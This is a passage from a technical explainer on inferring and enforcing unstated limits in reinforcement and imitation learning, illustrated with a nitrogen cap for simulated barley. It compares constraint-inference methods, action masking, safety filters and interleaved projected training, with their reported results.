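The likelihood is always highest at 18 kg, because a tighter limit makes Z smaller. However, Scobee and Sastry's method can miss this limit, because it stops adding constraints when the improvement in their measure of fit falls below a threshold, which they recommend setting at 0.1. Adding the 18 kg limit improves the fit by −ln(1 − q), so the method would ignore any limit that changes fewer than about 9.5% of seasons. More demonstrations would not help, because the improvement does not depend on how many there are.

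A limit cannot be inferred from demonstrations in which the expert never approaches it. The barley expert's water use cannot have exceeded about 6.4 cm in any test season, and the limit was 20 cm. If the demonstrations were similar, they are equally consistent with a 7 cm limit, the true limit and no limit. This ambiguity is harmless on the same field, where more water would bring little benefit. On a drier field, a policy with no water limit could exceed 20 cm, and one with a 7 cm limit could lose the crop.

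The form of the limit is also uncertain. An expert that stops at 18 kg might be following a cap on nitrogen, a cap on total fertiliser or a ban on nitrogen after a certain growth stage. All three rules could be consistent with the same 100 seasons of demonstrations but allow different actions in the next season.

Some methods report this uncertainty instead of a single answer. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn a probability distribution over candidate constraints. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a method for finding a constraint that is, with a chosen level of confidence, at least as strict as the true one. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define a set of feasible constraints and propose exploration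 strategies that limit the number of samples needed for inference.

If every demonstration on a field complied with its cap, the true limit cannot be below the highest recorded total. Setting the limit at that total, here 18 kg, is therefore certain to be strict enough. If the true limit is 20 kg, this choice gives up at most 2 kg of the allowance. This reasoning fails for recordings pooled from fields with different caps, because the highest total may come from a field with a looser cap.

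### Why the reward has to be known

An expert may stop at 18 kg of nitrogen because more would not raise the yield, because it would cost more than it earned, or because a rule forbids it. If grain sells for €0.20 per kg and a 2 kg dose of nitrogen costs €2.50, the dose must add more than 12.5 kg of grain to be profitable.

| Why the expert stops | Extra grain from one more dose | Extra profit | Inference if the reward is yield | Inference if the reward is profit |
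|---|---|---|---|---|
| No benefit | 0 kg | −€2.50 | No limit | No limit |
| Cost | 10 kg | −€0.50 | A limit | No limit |
| A rule | 30 kg | €3.50 | A limit | A limit |

In the second case, a learner rewarded only for yield infers a limit when the demonstrator was only saving money. If nitrogen later became cheaper, the learner would keep using too little. The opposite error is more dangerous. A learner whose reward overstates the price of nitrogen may attribute the low nitrogen use in the third case to price and miss a real limit.

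The method also assumes that the expert is good at its task. If PPO had failed to discover that more phosphorus would help barley, its low phosphorus use would look like compliance with a limit. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, expect that their own method, given poor demonstrations, would find constraints under which those demonstrations are optimal. They take the reward as given because many combinations of reward and constraint can produce the same behaviour.

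Scobee and Sastry's formula is exact only when actions have predictable results, but in a field the results also depend on the weather. The formula would treat a season with good weather as one the expert was more likely to choose. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the approach to systems with chance events and also estimates how much risk the expert accepts.

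### Learning the constraint with a neural network

Listing every candidate constraint is impractical when states and actions are continuous. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list with a neural network, ζ(s, a), whose output is near 1 for permitted decisions and near 0 for forbidden ones. Their method alternates between two steps:

1. PPO trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible while a Lagrange multiplier keeps its average cost, according to ζ, below a small number.
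2. The policy runs in the simulator. Training then raises ζ on the expert's decisions and lowers it on the policy's.

An extra term pushes ζ towards 1 so that the network forbids as little as possible. In barley, with yield as the reward, the first policy would apply far more nitrogen than the expert. The network would learn that the policy, unlike the expert, tends to apply doses when the total is already high, and the next policy would avoid those doses. The yield reward keeps encouraging overdoses, so the network should not run out of examples to learn from, as GAIL's classifier can.

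Anwar and colleagues set out to learn hard constraints, but they enforce a limit on expected cost. The network's output is never exactly 1, so every decision has some cost, and no policy could meet a limit of zero.

Their tests included two simulated robots that had to stay out of a region behind the starting point. Both the alternating method and a baseline that added the logarithm of a GAIL classifier's output to the known reward matched the expert. The researchers also gave the learned constraints to new robots, one of which had two disabled legs. Only the constraints from the alternating method allowed expert-level performance. With the GAIL-based constraints, the new robots committed no violations, but the constraints were so restrictive that the robots did worse than robots trained with no constraints. A grower might therefore do as well with the GAIL-based version if they only wanted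 a copy for the same field, but not if they wanted to use the limit elsewhere.

Gaurav and colleagues learn a constraint that holds on average. They fix a threshold β and look for a cost function c in two alternating steps. The first step finds the policy with the highest reward whose average cost is at most β, and adds it to a collection. The second adjusts c to make the policies in the collection as costly as possible while keeping the expert's average cost at or below β. Each policy that beats the expert by breaking the unknown constraint eventually becomes too costly, until only the expert's behaviour remains. They prove that this happens if only one policy achieves the best reward. In practice, they instead raise the average cost of a weighted mixture of the collected policies, which is easier to compute but has no such guarantee.

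They compared it with Anwar and colleagues' method and a GAIL-based baseline on two grid worlds and two versions of balancing a pole on a cart. The constraint error is the mean squared difference between the learned and true constraints, and the behaviour gap measures how differently the learner and the expert act, so lower values are better for both.

| Task | Constraint error: GAIL-based | Constraint error: Anwar | Constraint error: Gaurav | Behaviour gap: GAIL-based | Behaviour gap: Anwar | Behaviour gap: Gaurav |
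|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 1.76 | 1.73 | 0.36 |
| Grid B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 1.29 | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| Cart, move right | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 1.80 | 12.32 | 1.63 |
| Cart, middle | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 7.23 | 13.21 | 3.04 |

On Grid B and the first cart task, the GAIL-based learner behaved about as much like the expert as Gaurav and colleagues' learner did, although its constraint error was about six times as large. Close imitation is therefore poor evidence that a method has found the right limit. (Anwar and colleagues' method may have needed more tuning for these tasks, as Gaurav and colleagues acknowledge.)

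An average constraint allows for occasional violations in the demonstrations, which Scobee and Sastry's method cannot do. This is also a weakness when the limit is a seasonal cap, because a policy can satisfy the constraint on average and still exceed the cap in some seasons.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the alternating procedure. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) trains the constraint as a classifier in an outer step and the policy in an inner one.

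*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) is the closest parallel to the barley test. In it, Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded people steering simulated robots by keyboard, collecting 40 demonstrations per task with no violations. They then trained several learners that were given the task reward but not the constraints. Their own method, SafeQIL, uses a classifier to judge whether a state resembles the demonstrated ones, rather than inferring a constraint. It gives the normal reward in familiar states and a penalty in unfamiliar ones, and limits the estimated value of unfamiliar states.

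The table gives the average safety cost per episode. For Anwar and colleagues' method, it shows the better of two settings. "Variational" refers to the method that learns a distribution over constraints.

| Task | Human | No constraint | Anwar | Variational | GAIL-based | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals | 0 | 49.2 | 42.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 34.2 |
| Circle within boundaries | 0 | 392.2 | 34.1 | 5.5 | 34.0 | 29.3 |
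| Press buttons | 0 | 299.3 | 145.9 | 34.7 | 98.2 | 70.1 |
| Push a box | 0 | 245.4 | 178.8 | 55.8 | 88.0 | 57.2 |

Every learner had violations on every task, all of them added. On the last two tasks, the variational method had the lowest cost, but its reward was well below zero. The learners also needed trial runs, so they broke the constraints during training too.

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) removes the need for trial runs. Its method, CF-KKT, trains a model of the environment on the expert's recordings. It then makes small random changes to the expert's actions and uses the model to predict the reward. If the model predicts a higher reward than the expert earned, the method labels the change as a probable violation.

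They prove that this inference is correct under ideal conditions. Suppose a changed sequence of actions, followed by the best permitted continuation, would earn more reward than the expert did. If the sequence broke no constraint, the expert could have followed it and done better. An optimal expert could not have done better, so the sequence must break a constraint.

The proof requires a perfect expert, an exact model and a deterministic environment. Barley growing doesn't meet the last condition because the weather is unpredictable. After an unexpectedly good growing season, an extra dose may look profitable in hindsight even though the expert was right not to apply it, and the method would wrongly infer that a limit had prevented it.

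Zhang and colleagues compared CF-KKT with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also uses recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour. In four maze tasks, 14% to 21% of time steps were in violation with ICSDICE and 4% to 9% with CF-KKT. In five robot tasks, CF-KKT reduced average violations by 35% to 97%. The largest reduction was for a four-legged robot, from 87.5 violations per 1,000 steps to 2.8, but no robot task reached zero.

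The controller causes part of the remaining problem. In three of the mazes, even a planner with the true map spent 2% to 6% of its time in forbidden areas, because the controller cut across corners as it followed the planned route.

Inference becomes much easier when the form of the constraint is known. In another test, Zhang and colleagues' program had to infer only one number, such as the position of a boundary, from a single demonstration. For a true value of −3, it estimated −2.98 on one robot but −2.05 on another, which would have wrongly excluded nearly a whole unit of permitted space. A nutrient cap is also a single number, but their calculation for this case relies on gradients and would need adapting to fixed doses of fertiliser.

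### Learning from seasons labelled as bad

Examples of violations can narrow down a limit without any reward, because they supply an upper bound that compliant seasons alone cannot. If the highest compliant nitrogen total is 18 kg and somebody labels a season with 22 kg as a breach, the limit is at least 18 kg and below 22 kg.

*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) learns from such labels. It receives 50 runs labelled as undesirable, which earned high rewards but broke the constraints, and 200 unlabelled runs that mix good and bad behaviour. It is not given rewards or costs and cannot carry out trial runs. Because the labels apply to whole runs, the method has to work out which decisions led to the violations.

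A neural network gives each decision a cost between 0 and 1. Training draws one group of K labelled runs and one group of K unlabelled runs, and adds up the costs in each to get its average cost per run, S. It then minimises

−ln [exp(S_bad) / (exp(S_bad) + exp(S_unlabelled))]

which pushes the labelled group's score above the other's. Groups are more reliable than single runs, because a single unlabelled run may itself be bad. If 30% of the unlabelled runs are good, a group of eight contains at least one good run 94% of the time. The method finally clones the unlabelled runs, giving each a weight of exp(−cost/β), where β controls how sharply the weight falls as the learned cost rises.

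Three of the six test tasks involved robots with speed limits, and the other three were navigation problems. Costs and returns below are relative to a reference policy trained with the true rewards and costs. A cost of 0 means a policy is as safe as the reference, and a return of 1 means it earns the same reward.

| Task | Cost, plain cloning | Cost, SafeMIL | Cost, worst fifth of SafeMIL's runs | Return, plain cloning | Return, SafeMIL |
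|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 14.7 | 1.2 | 7.0 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Swimmer | 89.8 | 10.2 | 56.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ant | 38.5 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Circle | 83.4 | 39.2 | 106.5 | 1.08 | 0.94 |
| Goal | 10.3 | 5.6 | 40.7 | 1.70 | 1.46 |
| Button | −10.7 | −10.3 | 97.2 | 1.02 | 0.95 |

SafeMIL was much safer than plain cloning on the speed-limit tasks, with little or no loss of reward. On the Circle task, another form of weighted cloning did far better, with a cost of 4.8. On the Button task, SafeMIL's average cost was below the reference policy's, but the worst fifth of its runs averaged 97 above that level.

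Burnwal and colleagues report that SafeMIL's median performance was 3.7 times better than the best baseline's. This ratio is hard to interpret because zero on the scale is the reference policy's cost, so any result close to that cost looks many times better.

The same team's OSIL, from February 2026, goes further than reweighting the recordings. It learns a cost for each decision in a similar way, with an added term that encourages the network to treat decisions from the same short stretch of a run as similar. A second network, Q, then estimates the total future cost of an action. The policy minimises

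−E[ln π(a|s)] + α E[Q(s₀, π(s₀))]

where s₀ is the starting state. The first term is BC's log loss, and the second penalises the policy for choosing actions that lead to high cost. The weight α rises when the policy's choices look costlier than the recorded ones.

OSIL uses behaviour cloning in place of the missing reward. Burnwal and colleagues prove that a policy close enough to the one that produced the recorded runs cannot earn much less reward, so imitating high-reward runs keeps the reward high. On the same six tasks, OSIL was on average nearly 2.8 times as safe as the best baseline, with a similar reward. On the Circle task, it performed worse as the number of labelled runs fell from 50 to 5, and as more of them were mislabelled. When the bad examples included low-reward runs, none of the methods learned a safe policy.

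For barley, somebody would have to supply seasons that broke the limit. Their variety would matter as much as their number. If they all came from poor soils, the network could learn to classify seasons by soil instead of by total nitrogen.

### What the methods need and what they enforce

| Method | Reward | Trial runs or simulator | Bad examples | How it applies the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
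| Scobee and Sastry | Yes | A complete model of the environment | No | Removes forbidden actions from the model |
| Anwar and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Limits average learned cost |
| Gaurav and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Limits average learned cost |
| SafeQIL | Yes | Yes | No | Penalises unfamiliar states |
| CF-KKT | Yes | No, it learns a model from the recordings | No | Discards recorded steps that look unsafe |
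| SafeMIL | No | No | Yes | Gives costly runs less weight in cloning |
| OSIL | No | No | Yes | Penalises average learned cost |

None of these methods guarantees that a policy will stay within a hard limit. Scobee and Sastry's method comes closest because the policy cannot take actions that have been removed from the model, but the method may have missed a constraint. The other methods can learn the right limit and still produce a policy that breaks it.

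If the designer knows that the unstated limit is a seasonal cap on nitrogen, and that all the recordings from a field comply with it, they can use the highest recorded total as the limit and do not need most of these methods. They still have to make the policy stop at that total.

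## Restricting actions so that the limit cannot be exceeded

The simplest way to make a policy stop at a known total is to take away every dose that would exceed it. Penalties and multipliers make such a dose less attractive, but the simulator still applies it if the policy picks it. An *action mask* removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. For a nitrogen limit of 20 kg, a dose stays available only if

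total so far + dose ≤ 20.

### One masked decision

Suppose a barley field has had 16 kg of nitrogen and the policy can apply 2, 4, 6 or 8 kg. The mask removes the 6 kg and 8 kg doses, which had 8% of the probability between them. It then *renormalises* the remaining probabilities, dividing each by 0.92 so that they add up to 100% again.

| Action | Policy's probability | New total | Probability after masking |
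|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 16 kg | 76.1% |
| 2 kg of nitrogen | 10% | 18 kg | 10.9% |
| 4 kg of nitrogen | 8% | 20 kg | 8.7% |
| 6 kg of nitrogen | 5% | 22 kg | 0% |
| 8 kg of nitrogen | 3% | 24 kg | 0% |
| Phosphorus, potassium or water | 4% | 16 kg | 4.3% |

The usual method in a neural network is to replace the scores of forbidden actions with a huge negative number just before the softmax. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives −100,000,000 as an example. The exponential of that number is too small for a computer to store, so the probability becomes exactly zero. A smaller penalty can leave some probability on the forbidden actions. If doing nothing has a score of 0 and each of four forbidden doses has a score of −10, the policy still overdoses in about 0.7% of seasons with 40 days at the limit.

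The mask permits only doses that leave the total at 20 kg or less, so no season can exceed the limit, regardless of the weather or how poor the policy is. It requires only the running total, the dose sizes and the limit, not a model of the crop or soil.

The mask can enforce several limits as easily as one, because it can check nitrogen, phosphorus, potassium and water each against its own total. It always permits doing nothing, so the policy always has an action available.

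### An error at the boundary

The guarantee depends on a comparison that is easy to get wrong. The example policy in the WOFOST-Gym documentation stops only when the total is *above* the threshold, so it applies one more dose at exactly 20 kg. Changing "above" to "at or above" helps only when the doses add up to exactly 20 kg. The table shows the season total under each rule when every dose is the same size.

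| The rule stops when | 2 kg doses | 4 kg doses | 6 kg doses | 8 kg doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| total > 20 | 22 kg | 24 kg | 24 kg | 24 kg |
| total ≥ 20 | 20 kg | 20 kg | 24 kg | 24 kg |
| total + dose > 20 | 20 kg | 20 kg | 18 kg | 16 kg |

The documented rule breaks a 20 kg limit every season with all four dose sizes. A mask that used the same comparison would have done little to keep the barley copies within their limit. If BC's five excess doses were all 2 kg, this faulty mask would have allowed four of them, one in each of the four seasons when BC exceeded the limit, and blocked only one.

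Units can cause a similar error. In WOFOST-Gym, a separate setting controls how much fertiliser one unit of the policy's output represents, so an output of 3 means 6 kg if the setting is 2 kg. A mask that added 3 to the total would undercount by half. On a real farm, the total would also be too low if someone spread manure without recording it.

A tester can find these faults easily by running a policy that always selects the largest dose and checking whether every season ends within the limit.

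### What the mask leaves uncorrected

A mask would suit BC best, because its yield and nutrient mix were already close to the expert's. Blocking a few kilograms over 15 seasons would hardly change either. Solow and colleagues did not test this, but a correct mask would guarantee compliance.

The AIRL copy would also stay within the limit but still farm badly. Its nitrogen would fall from an average of 28.9 kg to at most 20 kg, which is still more than the expert used. Its phosphorus and potassium would probably stay far too low, because on most days much of the probability taken from applying nitrogen would go to doing nothing. A mask cannot add nitrogen, so it would not fix GAIL's main fault, which was using too little.

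A mask also does not save part of the allowance for later. If the AIRL copy spread its 28.9 kg evenly over the fertilising period, the mask would stop it about 70% of the way through, leaving the crop with no further nitrogen. The result would resemble the simple rule that applied nitrogen and water up to the limits without regard to timing. A policy can learn to save its allowance only if it trains with the mask, because it has to run out during training.

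### Masking during training

Masking during training changes what the network learns, as a small example from Huang and Ontañón shows. A policy has four actions with equal scores, takes the first and receives a reward of 1. The update to the scores is proportional to:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Action 3 masked | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

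The masked action's score gets no update, so the network learns nothing about that action. Huang and Ontañón prove that the resulting gradient is still a correct policy gradient, one that points in the direction that raises the masked policy's expected reward. The mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant, so the probabilities still change smoothly with the network's weights, as the theory requires.

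The program must use the masked probabilities in the update as well as when choosing actions. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) uses the term "naive" masking for applying the mask when choosing actions but not when updating. In Huang and Ontañón's tests, naive masking often scored well but made PPO's policy change abruptly between updates. On the largest map it took 49% of the training period to solve the task, compared with 18% for correct masking. AIRL must also use the masked probabilities in its classifier, which contains the policy's probability for each action.

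BC doesn't act in the environment during training, so masking its training matters less, but it still helps. In the earlier comparison of two copies, log loss favoured the copy that broke the limit in 39% of seasons, because it made fewer mistakes before reaching the limit. With a mask, that copy would never break the limit and would be the right choice. Masked training also exposes bad data. If a demonstration includes a forbidden dose, the masked policy gives the recorded action a probability of zero and the log loss becomes infinite (or very large, if the mask uses a finite score), so the designer has to remove that dose or correct the limit.

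GAIL and AIRL would probably gain more from masking, though nobody has tested this on barley. If actions are masked during training, the learner cannot overdose. The classifier then no longer needs examples of overdoses, which run out as the learner improves, and its training can focus on timing and the choice of nutrient. The learner would also train with an exhausted allowance, a situation that a policy masked only at run time would first encounter in use.

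### Does a hard-coded rule hide the reason for it?

Baja and colleagues object to building such rules into the environment because, they argue, this can reduce exploration and make it harder for the policy to learn why some actions are poor. They trained PPO to fertilise winter wheat in a simulated Dutch field, where it chose each week between no fertiliser and doses of up to 80 kg of nitrogen. They wanted at most four applications per season, all between the crop's emergence and its flowering. Instead of hard-coding these limits, they used Lagrange multipliers, with the permitted average violation set to zero.

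Baja and colleagues needed some restriction because policies in early experiments exploited the reward, which favoured efficient use of nitrogen, by waiting until just before harvest to fertilise. With the multipliers, the policies kept both rules in 2020, the only season plotted. Baja and colleagues tested on 39 years of weather but do not report how many seasons broke a rule. They also did not compare the multipliers with a mask, so their objection is an argument supported by a cited survey rather than a finding.

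The evidence on exploration from games mostly goes against them. Huang and Ontañón trained PPO to harvest resources in μRTS, a small strategy game where most random commands are invalid. On the largest map, a randomly chosen unit is valid only about 0.3% of the time. They compared masking invalid commands with penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for each one, on four map sizes.

With the mask, the policy earned the full 40 points on every map and found its first reward within 0.1% of the training period. With penalties instead, the policy averaged no more than 1 point on the three larger maps, whatever the size of the penalty. The largest penalty was generally the worst, and on the smallest map the policy scored no points with it because it learned to avoid acting. The advantage of masking over penalties should be smaller in barley, where 12 of the 16 actions remain legal after nitrogen runs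 out.

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explain part of the problem with unmasked training. A network uses the same weights in every state, so learning that an action is bad in many states also lowers its probability in states where it would be good. If the policy reaches a good state only after T updates, they prove under certain conditions that the action's probability there is at most

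e^(−K) / n

where n is the number of actions and K is the suppression accumulated over those updates. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, the command to go down a staircase works only on a staircase. Its probability there fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% during unmasked training, and stayed below 1% for more than 100 million frames. A fertiliser policy could suffer in the same way. Penalties for doses at 20 kg could suppress useful doses at 18 kg, since the two situations look almost the same to the network.

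Policies trained without a mask usually end up performing about as well as masked ones. Zabounidis and colleagues report final Craftax scores of 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one, using the strongest of three network designs. On an easier version of the game, the unmasked policy scored slightly higher. Masking therefore mainly saves training time, unless forbidden actions are so common that an unmasked policy never finds a reward.

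Barley has its own exploration problem, which partly supports Baja and colleagues. An untrained policy that picks at random from its 16 actions would apply about 1.25 kg of nitrogen a day and use up a 20 kg allowance in about 16 days. At first, a masked learner would therefore get almost no data on the effects of late doses. A learner with only a penalty would get that data, but from a field that had already received several times the limit. Starting from a BC copy avoids both problems, because the copy already spreads about 17 kg over the season.

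Baja and colleagues' point about learning the reason for a rule is better supported. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the mask after training, the Craftax score fell from 45.6 to −0.9. The policy had never had to learn which actions were valid. Huang and Ontañón found a smaller drop, from 40 points to between 17 and 34, depending on the map.

How much this matters depends on the rule. A late dose of nitrogen does little for the crop and may run off, so a policy can learn from the simulator why it is a poor choice, and may also learn useful exceptions to a fixed date. With a legal cap, the soil does not change abruptly between 19 and 20 kg, so the policy cannot learn the reason for the cap from simulated crops, and the designer can simply leave the mask on.

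A network can also be taught the rule while a mask is in place. Zabounidis and colleagues did this by training the network to predict which actions were valid. This raised the policy's score with the mask from 45.6 to 48.8, and the policy still scored 43.2 when the network's own predictions replaced the mask. The predictions were 99% accurate, which is good enough for a game, but they would be a poor replacement for an exact mask on a nutrient cap, which takes only one line of arithmetic. If the predictions were wrong on 1% of days, they would permit a forbidden dose at least once in a third of seasons with 40 days at the limit.

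### Limits that need a prediction

A mask is this simple only because the policy controls the total. For a limit on an outcome, such as nutrient runoff, the program has to predict what each action will lead to. Baja and colleagues tried to constrain two outcomes, the nitrogen surplus (nitrogen supplied minus nitrogen in the harvested grain) and the efficiency of nitrogen use. The network that was meant to predict these costs did so poorly. A policy trained for profit under a target of at most 40 kg of surplus had a median surplus of 120 kg. (As printed, their formula charges a cost when the surplus is inside the target range. This is presumably a misprint, but if the program did the same, it would explain the result.)

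*Safety filters* are the usual tool for such limits in robotics. A filter checks each action the policy proposes and changes it if it is unsafe. Many filters use *projection*, which replaces an unsafe action u with the nearest safe one:

Π(u) = the v in C that minimises ‖v − u‖²

where C is the set of safe actions in the current state. For a seasonal cap and a dose on a continuous scale, C runs from zero to the remaining allowance, so projection just cuts the dose to what is left. In the masked decision above, it would turn the 6 kg and 8 kg doses into 4 kg. The average dose would then be 0.84 kg instead of the mask's 0.57 kg, because the mask gives most of the removed probability to doing nothing.

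Projection can change the proportions of a mixture. Suppose a policy could apply three nutrients at once and proposed 3 kg of nitrogen, 2 kg of phosphorus and 1 kg of potassium when only 4 kg remained under a combined limit. The nearest safe action reduces each by two-thirds of a kilogram, which cuts nitrogen by 22% and potassium by 67%.

Finding C is the hard part. An action can be harmless now and still make a later violation unavoidable, as when a car enters a bend too fast to stay on the road. The filter must keep the system in states from which some sequence of actions stays safe indefinitely. For a fertiliser cap of 20 kg, every total up to 20 kg is such a state because the policy can always stop applying fertiliser.

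Jung, Anthony and colleagues (2024), in *RAIL*, built a filter of this kind for robots that imitate recorded demonstrations. The robot always holds a backup plan for coming to a safe stop. The filter works in cycles:

1. The imitation policy proposes a plan of 32 steps, of which the robot will carry out the first 8 or 16.
2. The filter calculates the whole volume the robot could sweep through during those first steps, erring on the large side, and checks that it touches no obstacle.
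3. It looks for a new safe stop that could follow them.
4. If both checks succeed, the robot carries out the steps and stores the new backup plan. Otherwise it follows the old one.

A robot that can stop safely at the start can therefore always stop safely. In simulation, the filter removed every collision. The table compares it with two unfiltered policies, Diffusion Policy and ACT. Collisions are reported as a share of all time steps, and "safe success" means finishing the task with no violations.

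| Task and policy | Collisions | Success | Safe success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, Diffusion Policy | 5.2% | 100% | 15% | 278 |
| The same with the filter | 0% | 97% | 97% | 310 |
| Moving a can, Diffusion Policy | 27.2% | 78% | 58% | 723 |
| The same with the filter | 0% | 68% | 68% | 1,385 |
| Moving a can, ACT | 35.4% | 74% | 62% | 1,435 |
| The same with the filter | 0% | 58% | 58% | 1,294 |

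The maze result overstates the filter's benefit because Jung and colleagues deliberately included collisions in the demonstrations. The can task is closer to the barley experiment because all 184 demonstrations were safe. The unfiltered imitation policies still collided, so they did not copy those collisions from the demonstrations.

The filter's drawbacks are also clearer there. It lowered the raw success rate of both policies, partly because they had been succeeding by pushing clutter out of the way. With Diffusion Policy, the task took nearly twice as long because the policy kept generating plans that the filter rejected. Across settings, the filter changed the rate of safe success by between −18 and +16 percentage points. On a real robot arm, each plan took 0.42 seconds, which would be negligible for a farm that makes one decision a day.

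The guarantee requires knowing where the obstacles are and predicting how the robot will move. Runoff depends on rain, which is far less predictable than a robot arm. A farmer also has no equivalent of stopping safely, because fertiliser cannot be taken back off the field. The filter could therefore allow a dose only if the weather were certain to stay dry until the fertiliser had soaked in. If forecasts of enough dry days were wrong 10% of the time, a policy that relied on one for each of five doses would cause runoff in about 41% of seasons.

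### Training towards safe actions

A filter that often overrules the policy can leave the system far from the behaviour it was meant to imitate. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, use the filter during training and then run the network without it. Each round takes one imitation step, then several safety steps that pull the network's own actions towards their projections onto the safe set. The number of safety steps per round grows slowly as training proceeds.

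A single dose shows how this differs from a penalty. Suppose the recordings say 6 kg but only 4 kg is allowed. A penalty of weight λ on the squared excess leads the network to

4 + 2 / (1 + λ) kg,

which is 4.18 kg when λ is 10 and above 4 kg for every finite λ. With alternating steps, an imitation step might move the network from 4 kg to 4.2 kg. If each safety step then halves the excess, three steps bring it to 4.025 kg and eight to 4.0008 kg. More safety steps reduce the excess without any change to the imitation step. The excess still never reaches exactly zero, so a hard cap would need a small margin. Cao and Borrelli use one in their main experiment, where the filter treats a racetrack as 2 cm narrower than it is.

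They prove that the network's actions on the training states approach the safe set if the number of safety steps keeps growing and each step moves the actions consistently towards safety. The program must recalculate the projections at every step. If it keeps them fixed during a block and the network cannot represent the projected actions exactly, training can stall outside the safe set.

The main experiment is a simulated car race. The expert is a planning program, and DAgger collects its corrections. The filter tries 57 alternatives around each proposed action and accepts one only if the car could then brake towards the centre of the track without leaving it. Lap times include only laps completed before the first violation.

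| Driver | Episodes with a violation | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 31 of 120 (26%) | 5.171 s |
| Expert with the filter | none | 5.219 s |
| BC copy of the expert | 55 of 360 (15%) | 5.144 s |
| BC copy of the filtered expert | 24 of 360 (7%) | 5.189 s |
| Penalty, at its best weight | 21 of 360 (6%) | 5.136 s |
| Alternating steps | 7 of 720 (1%) | 5.139 s |

The filtered expert had no violations in testing, but its copy had them in 7% of episodes, which repeats the barley result in another setting. Alternating steps did much better than the copy without losing speed. Four of the six training runs had no violations, and the seven violating episodes came from the other two.

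Cao and Borrelli point out that the theory does not explain this success. The filter corrected the action on only 6% to 7.5% of the states used in the safety steps. Because the network shares its weights between states, about nine-tenths of each block's effect fell on actions that needed no correction. This violates the theory's condition that each step move the actions consistently towards safety.

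The benefit came from the training data instead. When Cao and Borrelli trained plain BC from scratch on data collected during an alternating run, 4% of episodes had a violation, compared with 31% when they used data collected during ordinary BC training. The safety steps had kept the car in situations where the expert's advice was safer. In barley, the expert seldom reached a limit, so corrections would also be rare and the proof would probably not apply there either.

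A violation rate of 1% is excellent for an unfiltered network, but a hard limit allows no violations. Cao and Borrelli call a run-time filter a sensible fallback, because their guarantees cover only the training states.

### What each technique must know

Checking a dose against a seasonal cap at run time takes a single addition, so there is little reason to train a network to do without the check. Such training is easier to justify when checking is slow or the designer cannot predict the outcome well.

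| Technique | What it must know | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Mask on doses | The running total, the true size of each dose and the limit | No season exceeds the limit, with any policy and any weather |
| Projection of a continuous dose onto a cap | The running total and the limit | The same |
| Jung and colleagues' filter | The obstacles, how the robot will move and a way to stop safely | No collisions, as long as the predictions stay within their assumed error |
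| Cao and Borrelli's alternating steps | The safe actions in each training state | Actions approach safety on the training states, under conditions that racing did not meet |
| Baja and colleagues' multipliers | The cost of each decision during training | None for a single season, since they constrain the average |
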